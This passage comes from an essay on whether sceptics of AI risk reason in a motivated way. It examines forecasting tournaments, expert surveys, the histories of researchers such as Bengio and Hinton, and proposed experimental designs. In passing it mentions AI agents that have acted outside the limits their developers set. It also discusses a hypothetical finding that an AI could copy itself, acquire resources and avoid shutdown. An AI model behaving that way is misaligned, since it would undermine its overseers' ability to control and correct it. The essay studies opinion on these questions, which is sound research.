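Paul sees the same robot. He can no longer defend 10% for AGI, so he raises his estimate to 40% as well, but he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. His new numbers imply that AGI would cause a catastrophe at most one time in forty, down from one in ten. When someone asks about this, he says that the robot was obviously docile.

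Paul has made an offsetting revision, which means he lowered P(R|C) as P(C) rose, so that his total risk estimate stayed the same. If he is protecting the conclusion that there is nothing to worry about, we would expect him to do this whenever evidence forces him to raise his capability forecast. His two new numbers are coherent, so they would pass a coherence check, and the revision can be detected only by comparing them with his old answers.

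How dangerous people think AGI is depends on what they imagine it will be like, and the AI that arrives may be easier to control than the one they imagined. Many older warnings described a machine that would cause a disaster by following an instruction literally, because it didn't understand what people meant. Chatbots learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually do understand what people mean. Someone whose fear rested on the literal-minded machine could reasonably lower their estimate of the risk from AGI, if it is built. A worried person would reply that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and they could both be sincere.

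People who have no wish to dismiss the risk also revise their estimates this way. In the 2023 project, three worried participants said they had lowered their risk estimates because politicians and the public started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4.

The size of the revision may help to distinguish the two cases. Paul's AGI forecast went up by a factor of four, and his conditional risk had to come down by the same factor to keep the total at 1%. There is no reason to expect an honest reassessment of the robot to offset the increase exactly. If a hundred people reassessed it honestly, some of their totals should rise and others fall. If all hundred totals stayed the same through several surprises, that would be hard to attribute to chance, though it could come from laziness, since people who have told everyone that their P(doom) is 1% may simply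 repeat the number.

If a docile robot led Paul to lower his conditional risk, a disobedient one should lead him to raise it. Seeing whether he does would also help show whether his reasoning is motivated. Worried people can make the opposite revision when progress stalls and AGI seems further away. Someone who wants to keep their estimate at 30% may decide that a late AGI would arrive more suddenly and be more dangerous.

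### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

The tournament's participants wrote down their AI forecasts before the surprises came, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests. This table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
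|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median domain expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, both too late. If the four results were independent, an observer who had no idea beforehand which group understood AI better should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But improvements in the same sort of language model led to all four, so the results are far from independent and the real odds should be much lower.

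The superforecasters also expected slower progress than the experts did in climate technology, which a wish to dismiss AI risk would not explain. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters were therefore more accurate than the experts about climate technology but less accurate about AI, as we should expect of people who generally think that technology moves slowly. Expecting little change was generally a good habit, although it failed badly on AI. Over all 38 questions, an algorithm that always predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

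Forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. People with low risk estimates might have been less accurate if they were ignoring evidence, but this is a weak test of motivated reasoning about AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects and a motive might affect only the answers that bear on AI.

The superforecasters' errors also don't show that their risk estimates should have been much higher, because adopting the AI experts' AGI forecast would barely have changed those estimates. We can't learn from the scores how participants reacted to being wrong, because participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022.

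### Forecasters who were surprised more than once

Other projects asked for new forecasts after the first surprises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 to predict AI's scores on benchmarks such as MATH. Both AI experts and superforecasters predicted too little progress, and the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

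The superforecasters repeated the same error after a year of feedback, which looks like stubbornness, but a low forecast for a mathematics test does little to help anyone avoid thinking about extinction. They may have treated the first year as a fluke, as has often been right after a surprising year, or they may have known less than the researchers about what was coming.

AI experts have also continued to underestimate progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made in November and December 2025, including some about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of fifteen,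 so the percentages make the jump look more dramatic than it was. Still, these experts had already seen three years of results like those in the table when they made their forecasts.

### What the same people said nine months later

The same people take the panel's surveys repeatedly, so their answers can show how individuals changed. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, members used the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" to estimate how large AI's impact would be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

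The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. About three quarters of the 264 people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The same people answered both times, so new members joining can't explain the change. The change could still be unrepresentative if people who lost interest in AI also dropped out of the panel.

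The superforecasters were therefore willing to revise their views, at least on how much AI will matter. But a bigger impact may have been welcome news to many of them, because about 70% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. The question about AI's impact covers cures and economic growth as well as disasters, so their answers are weak evidence of how they handle unwelcome news.

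In the 2026 survey, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Together these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050.

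The superforecasters also now expected slightly faster AI progress than the experts did, although they had predicted slower progress on every AI test in the tournament. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Some of this change may be due to different people and a different definition of AGI, but it would be hard to argue that superforecasters in 2026 are unwilling to expect powerful AI.

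There is no matching series for risk, because the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026 and the institute has not published earlier answers to that question from the same people. We can still work out how large a change to expect. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate as 5%. An expert with these numbers who moved 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise their overall estimate from 5% to 5.8%, though many people would report both as 5%.

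### When different people answer

The tournament and the panel surveyed different groups of experts, so the gap between their risk estimates is not evidence that anyone made an offsetting revision. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, after AI had improved enormously, the panel's experts gave a 5% chance, using the same definition of a catastrophe. The tournament's figure came from 30 people with an interest in existential risk, while the panel includes economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and company staff. The panel's experts were also no more confident about AGI, giving it an 80% chance by 2100 under the new definition, compared with 87% in the tournament.

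AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors of machine-learning papers several times, which gives a longer series. Its surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which will exist when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third of these surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
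|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, AI researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Their estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, did not change. A critic might conclude that they had ignored the news to keep a comfortable risk estimate.

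The survey question tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and then asks how good or bad its long-run effects will be. The 5% median is therefore a conditional risk, P(R|C), with no deadline. News that the technology is coming sooner has no direct effect on P(R|C), so coherent respondents should keep the same estimate unless they think an early arrival would be more dangerous. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power without telling respondents to assume anything, and the median was again 5% in both years. But this question had no deadline either, so someone who always expected the technology eventually has little reason to change their answer when the forecast arrival moves from 2060 to 2047.

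If researchers had been making offsetting revisions, their conditional risk estimates should have fallen as their timelines shortened. The median didn't fall, which is evidence that they weren't, but only slight evidence, because someone motivated to keep a low estimate of risk with no time limit would not need to revise anything when only the date changed. Also, 5% is a popular round number, and a median can stay at such a number while many people change their estimates.

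The 2023 survey also invited a broader group. It went to authors from six conferences and journals, while the 2022 survey went to authors from two large conferences. This change might have produced an earlier date even if no individual had changed their mind, though 13 years is a lot to explain this way. Wording also had a large effect on the dates. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every task, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116.

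A better survey would ask the same people each year for P(C), P(R|C) and P(R), all with the same deadline, and report how each person's answers changed as well as the group medians. A researcher could then separate people whose P(R) rose with their P(C) from those who lowered their P(R|C) to compensate, and ask the second group what they had learned about control.

### Revisions promised in advance

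Forecasters can also say in advance how a surprise would change their estimates. The institute's new dashboard collects such forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, four leading language models predicted the top score that any AI would have in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their median was 176. They also gave a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of that risk rose, and the group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. The models learned from human writing and may have picked up human biases, but the dashboard records in advance how much they would revise their estimates and when, and few people have made comparable forecasts.

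The sceptics in the 2023 project are an exception. They considered whether a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself and keep running without human help, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1% to 1.0%.

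This commitment also affects what the sceptic should believe if there is no finding by 2030. A sceptic with exactly those numbers can give the finding at most a 10% chance, since a 10% chance of a 1.0% risk already accounts for their whole 0.1% estimate. If they give it a 5% chance and 2030 arrives without it, they should lower their risk estimate to about 0.05%. The worried participants would be reassured too, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing.

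Rosenberg and colleagues ranked this among the best questions they found for bringing the two sides together by 2030, but the expected effect is small. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, they calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Even a tenfold increase in the sceptic's risk estimate would bring it only to 1%. The question is therefore more useful for checking whether people revise their beliefs as they said they would than for settling how dangerous AI is.

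The question is still open in October 2026. AI agents can work unaided for much longer than they could in 2023, and some have acted outside the limits their developers set, but no evaluator appears to have clearly reported all three abilities in one system. A future finding may also be disputed, because the AI might copy itself only inside a simulated network, or one system might show two of the abilities and another the third. Sceptics could fairly object that this isn't what they had in mind, but the objection would be more convincing if they said now which demonstrations would count.

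Sceptics can start revising their risk estimates before 2030. Suppose the sceptic who gave the finding a 5% chance in 2023 has watched AI agents improve and now gives it 50%. If they still accept their conditional estimates of 1.0% with the finding and 0.05% without it, their risk estimate should already be about 0.5%. If it is still 0.1%, they should be able to say which conditional estimate they have lowered, and why.

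## Which belief came first

Nora doubted that AGI was near long before anyone told her it could be dangerous, whereas Paul started doubting it only after he had heard the warning. The warning could therefore have caused Paul's doubt but not Nora's. Telling the two cases apart requires a dated record of what each of them believed, which a survey doesn't provide.

Doubting AGI before hearing about its dangers is stronger evidence against motivated reasoning than doubting it afterwards is evidence for it. Suppose that nine in ten motivated sceptics began to doubt AGI after hearing about the dangers, and that six in ten unmotivated sceptics did too. An observer who gives a sceptic a 50% chance of being motivated should raise this to 60% if the doubt came after the warning, and lower it to 20% if it came before. These proportions are invented, but many unmotivated people must have first heard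 about AGI and its dangers in the same conversation.

The observer shouldn't rule out motivated reasoning entirely, because people can form a belief honestly and later hold on to it because they want it to be true. Nora could have reached 10% honestly and then, once she knew what AGI might do, become reluctant to give that figure up. It is also hard to be sure that someone had never encountered the argument for AI risk. Alan Turing wondered in the 1950s whether people could keep thinking machines in a subservient position, and many computer scientists saw *2001* or *WarGames* before they had any technical opinions.

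### Three histories

If Nora doesn't want to dismiss the risk, her AGI forecast should stay at 10% after the warning, because the warning contains no news about robots, and she should respond to later progress as readily as before. If she does want to dismiss it, her forecast might drop after the warning, or she might begin to find fault with robots that would once have impressed her. To detect this, a researcher would need several of her forecasts from both before and after the warning.

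When the warning comes first, as it did for Paul, doubt can follow with or without a motive. An unmotivated person might hear the warning, realise she doesn't know when AGI will arrive, read forecasts that disagree, and end up at 10%. Paul ended up there too, but he made up his mind before reading anything. It therefore helps to know how quickly the doubt appeared and whether the person had learned anything technical by then, although even a quick doubt can come from a sensible backward inference.

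Other people adopt both beliefs at once. Suppose a student, Mei, joins a laboratory where everybody thinks that AGI is a century off and that talk of extinction is silly, and within a month she agrees. If she had joined an AI safety reading group instead, she might have come to expect AGI by 2035 and a serious risk of catastrophe. Neither belief caused the other, so it would be more useful to see what happens to them when she changes laboratory than to ask which came first. If she trusted her colleagues because they knew more than she did, she should keep their views until she meets better evidence. If she wanted to fit in, both beliefs should change soon after she moves, although a quick change wouldn't be conclusive, because her new colleagues' opinions are also some evidence.

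### Russell's charge

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell accuses some AI researchers of responding to warnings about the dangers of reaching their field's goal by denying that it can be reached. His main example is the claim, in a 2016 report for AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

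Russell knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers making this claim in public, and he found no argument for it in the report. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against anything that looks like an attack, though he found it odd to defend a field by predicting that it will fail.

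The sentence may mean less than Russell thinks. In AI100's *Overview*, it comes shortly after a complaint about frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels, and it begins "Unlike in the movies". The authors may have wanted to rule out only armies of robots, not a program that can outthink people. Still, they could have reassured readers by saying only that no such robots were coming soon, but they added that such robots were probably impossible.

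Russell's comparison also works only if the same people previously believed in the goal. Seventeen people, including an economist and a law professor, jointly made the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). Russell's article quotes no earlier statement by any of them that superhuman AI was possible.

One of the seventeen, Oren Etzioni, had made a similar claim in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), saying that most computer scientists would see no reason why AI shouldn't happen within a million years. A year later he co-wrote a report that called superhuman robots probably impossible, though co-authors needn't agree with every phrase. He made both statements after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous, so they don't show what he thought before the book.

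Some researchers may have changed their minds for technical reasons, because rapid progress on some abilities can make the missing ones more obvious. In 2015, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had a system that could beat people at Atari games but still failed at long-range planning and other things a five-year-old can manage. But most of the news in those years was more encouraging about AI progress. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor, told The New Yorker that 25 years earlier he had felt there were gaping holes in the field's ideas, but no longer did.

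Experts can also underrate their own field when no catastrophe is at stake. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio dismissed its captions as automatic associations between objects and words, without any understanding. Paul treats good news about AI in much the same way, although Poggio's judgment had nothing to do with AI risk.

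Russell's evidence therefore shows that a panel of researchers made a strong claim without defending it, but not that a warning had changed any of their minds. Even if one had, it is coherent to infer that AGI is unlikely from the belief that catastrophe is unlikely, though that inference could hardly justify calling AGI "impossible".

### Two researchers who became worried

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 post, Yoshua Bengio describes resisting the risk argument before he accepted it. He had read *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood its warnings about losing control of superhuman AI. But he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so he carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

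When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had argued in his papers would need ingredients that AI still lacked. He came to expect, with 90% confidence, human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. His concern grew over the following winter and spring. He signed a letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

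Bengio recalls doubting AI's capability before he read Russell's book, because his results had seemed far from human abilities for most of a career that began in 1986. When he raised his capability forecast, his concern rose too, as you would expect if his beliefs were coherent and he had taken Russell's argument seriously. But he also suspects motivated reasoning. He writes that researchers find it painful to think their life's work may be destructive, and that people look for comfort in reassuring arguments. His doubt may have begun innocently and then lasted longer than it should have. He had several years between reading Russell and trying ChatGPT when he could have studied AI safety more closely. Not doing so was sensible if AGI was a century away, but someone avoiding the subject would have done the same.

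Bengio didn't reach the conclusion he wanted. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like somebody to convince him that there is no need to worry. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. In another interview with TIME, he said that people are very good at holding inconsistent beliefs when this helps them reach their goals, save face or fit into a group. If so, a motive may affect only how much someone thinks about their forecasts, and not the forecasts themselves, so a survey in 2019 might have found nothing wrong with Bengio's forecasts.

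A reporter from The New Yorker recorded Geoffrey Hinton's views before he changed his mind. At a meeting of the Royal Society, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, he said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

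In 2015 Hinton thought that AI was far off and would be hard to control. By May 2023, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he thought it might outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, and he had left Google to talk about the dangers. His public concern followed a change in his capability forecast, while his view of control had hardly changed. This fits coherent belief very well. He loved the work and Google paid him for it, so he had an obvious motive to dismiss the danger, but he still told a reporter that controlling AI would be difficult. Believing that AI was far off may have made it easier for him to carry on with the work.

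He has since predicted that AI will surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade (Fortune, 2026). He may well be right, but he made this forecast after becoming famous for warning about AI, so the order of his beliefs can't rule out a motive to expect rapid progress.

### Doubts older than the debate

In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that when he arrived there as a student in 1972, nearly everyone told him neural networks were a waste of time. The following year, in an official report, the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols. Hinton recalled that Lighthill thought it could never be efficient enough because the amount of computation would explode. After the report, there were almost no university jobs in AI in Britain.

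Lighthill's objection was about computation and wasn't a reaction to warnings about extinction. But he died in 1998, so his case can't show how an early doubter reacts to the modern risk argument. Hinton's colleagues at Edinburgh are an imperfect example too. They doubted his method but believed another would produce intelligent machines, and Hinton was recalling their opinions fifty years later, after he had turned out to be right.

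Etzioni is a more useful example, because he took part in both debates. According to The New Yorker, he had written a brief paper decades earlier about the philosophical questions Bostrom raises, and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He considered the danger and the date together, so the order of his beliefs doesn't rule out that he wanted to put the problem aside. But the paper's timing counts against the motive Russell suggests. Few people were attacking AI as an existential danger then, so he had little reason to defend it.

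### What memory and famous cases leave out

Most of these histories come from people describing their own past, and people often remember their former opinions badly. Accounts of Hinton's old forecast, for example, differ. In 2015 he said 2070 at the earliest, 55 years away. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he had once expected to wait up to 50 years. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the journalist who interviewed him in 2023 says his estimate was maybe 100 years. These figures may refer to different dates and levels of ability, but a researcher who had only one of them wouldn't know that the others differ.

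Hinton told the same programme that he was "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". The New Yorker's report shows that he had thought about control before 2023, though we might conclude otherwise from the interview alone.

A wish to look reasonable can distort memory too. If someone asks Paul which belief came first, he will probably remember that driverless cars arrived late and say he always doubted AGI. He could say this sincerely, since the cars were late and he did notice. People who became worried also have a good story, in which evidence overcame their resistance.

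Famous cases are also a poor sample. Journalists are more likely to interview scientists who turn against their own inventions than researchers who thought AGI was distant in 2015 and still think so. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who saw the same progress and did not become worried. Hinton told his Edinburgh interviewer that LeCun expects people to be able to make AI do what they want because they will have built it. Telling only Bengio's and Hinton's stories makes it look as if seeing progress naturally leads researchers to worry.

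Even a random sample of five sceptics would prove little. If all five had doubted AGI before hearing about the danger, the true proportion among sceptics could still be as low as 55%, because at that proportion a sample of five would give the same result about one time in twenty.

### Dated records and repeated surveys

Archives can show what scientists used to believe without relying on their memories. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the programs called expert systems, told The New Yorker in 2015 that AI was "eons away". His papers and interviews from the 1970s and 1980s could show whether he had always thought so. A researcher could check several hundred scientists this way, taking their names from an old conference programme so that later fame didn't affect the choice. Reviewers who don't know the date or author of each statement could then assess it.

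However, people usually hold a belief before they first write it down. A scientist might have privately doubted AGI since graduate school and had no reason to say so until a reporter called about Bostrom's book. This scientist's written record would look exactly like Paul's. Scientists also write for an audience, and those who think a goal is impossible have an incentive to leave that out of a grant application.

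Panels get round this by asking everyone the same questions at regular intervals, whether or not they have something to say. A researcher can then check whether one belief predicts later changes in the other, for example with

later P(C) = a × earlier P(C) + b × earlier P(R) + other influences

If b is positive, people with low risk estimates ended up with lower capability forecasts than we would expect from their earlier forecasts. Their views on risk may have lowered their capability forecasts, but a positive b doesn't prove it.

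But b can be positive even when neither belief affects the other. Suppose Omar normally gives AGI a 30% chance and Julia normally gives it 10%. On the day of the first survey, Omar has just read about a failed product and Julia has just watched an impressive demonstration, so both say 20%. They give their usual estimates for catastrophe, 3% for Omar and 1% for Julia. A year later, their AGI forecasts are back at 30% and 10%. Their earlier risk estimates predicted this difference only because those estimates reflected their usual views about AGI better than their earlier AGI forecasts did.

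An outside influence that changes both beliefs can also make one seem to cause the other. If Omar takes a job at an AI company, the job might make him less worried within a week but change his forecasts more slowly. Asking people twice within a month would show how much their answers vary by chance, and comparing people with their own averages would remove stable differences between them. Neither method would correct for the effect of a new job. An annual survey would also miss someone like Paul, who went from hearing the warning to doubting AGI in a single conversation.

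### A public talk at Harvard

Researchers can directly observe which belief came first only if they are present when people first hear the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes close to such an observation. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

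About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Afterwards, people also said how much they had already known about the argument:

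| Knew about the argument before | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about it. The correlation between familiarity and the change in estimate was −0.38. The fall in experts' estimates came from two people.

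Under Bayes' rule, we should expect roughly this pattern, because someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their mind much on hearing it again. But people who have argued about AI for years may also have become unwilling to change their minds, which would produce the same table. The result gives some support to Field's idea that low concern comes from unfamiliarity, since people who knew little became more worried once they heard the case. However, familiarity had no significant correlation with risk estimates before the event, whereas if Field's idea were right, people who already knew the argument should have arrived more worried than the rest.

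The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much people would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by an equally good speaker who thought the risk was tiny. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, when people shaken by the talk may have felt they hadn't known much before. Probably few people who share Paul's wish to dismiss the risk would choose to attend such an event.

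Kestin and Soares didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so their survey can't show whether a newcomer who went from 50% to 70% had decided that AGI was more likely or that it would be harder to control. Questions about P(C) and P(R|C) would have shown which belief changed, and whether anyone, like Paul, gave AGI a lower probability after hearing what it might do.

### Randomising which argument comes first

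Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, used a design that researchers could adapt to AI. They asked 124 students for their opinions on six issues, such as animal testing and the death penalty. Each student then read six arguments for a position on one issue, six against a position on a second, and three on each side of a third, with the issues assigned at random. Students rated arguments they agreed with as better, but their opinions still moved towards the side they had read, and on average did not move when the arguments were mixed. A sceptic who calls the case for AI risk weak may therefore still be somewhat influenced by it, so an AI version should measure people's forecasts as well as their ratings of the arguments.

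In that version, everyone would read the same two articles, one on the evidence for and against rapid progress in AI and the other on why AGI could be dangerous. Half would read the progress article first and half the danger article first. Everyone would estimate P(C) and P(R|C) before they started and after each article. As in Little and Nunnari's experiments, everyone would have the same information by the end, so if the people who read about danger first gave lower AGI forecasts, it would mean that the warning had affected how they read the evidence about progress.

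Wishful thinking still might not explain this result. An alarming story can make a whole subject seem far-fetched, or people can reach a conclusion early and adjust their other premises to fit it. To help test this, a third group could first read about AGI curing diseases and ending poverty. This group should also lower its forecasts if dramatic claims in general make people doubt AGI, but raise them if people believe what they would like to be true. If individual AGI forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points, each group would need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

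The participants would have to be new to the debate, because nobody can choose the order in which Etzioni or Bengio first heard the arguments. The experiment could show that warnings sometimes create doubts about capability, but not how many of today's sceptics came to doubt it that way.

None of the main surveys of AI opinion has used such a design. Field, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares did not randomise which argument people met first. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast guests with each other instead of following each guest's statements over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is best placed to fill part of this gap, since hundreds of its members have already answered twice about AI's impact. The institute would need to publish those members' repeated estimates of the risk of catastrophe alongside their AGI forecasts. It would also need to ask new members when they expect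 AGI and what they have already heard about its risks, before the first survey mentions any danger.
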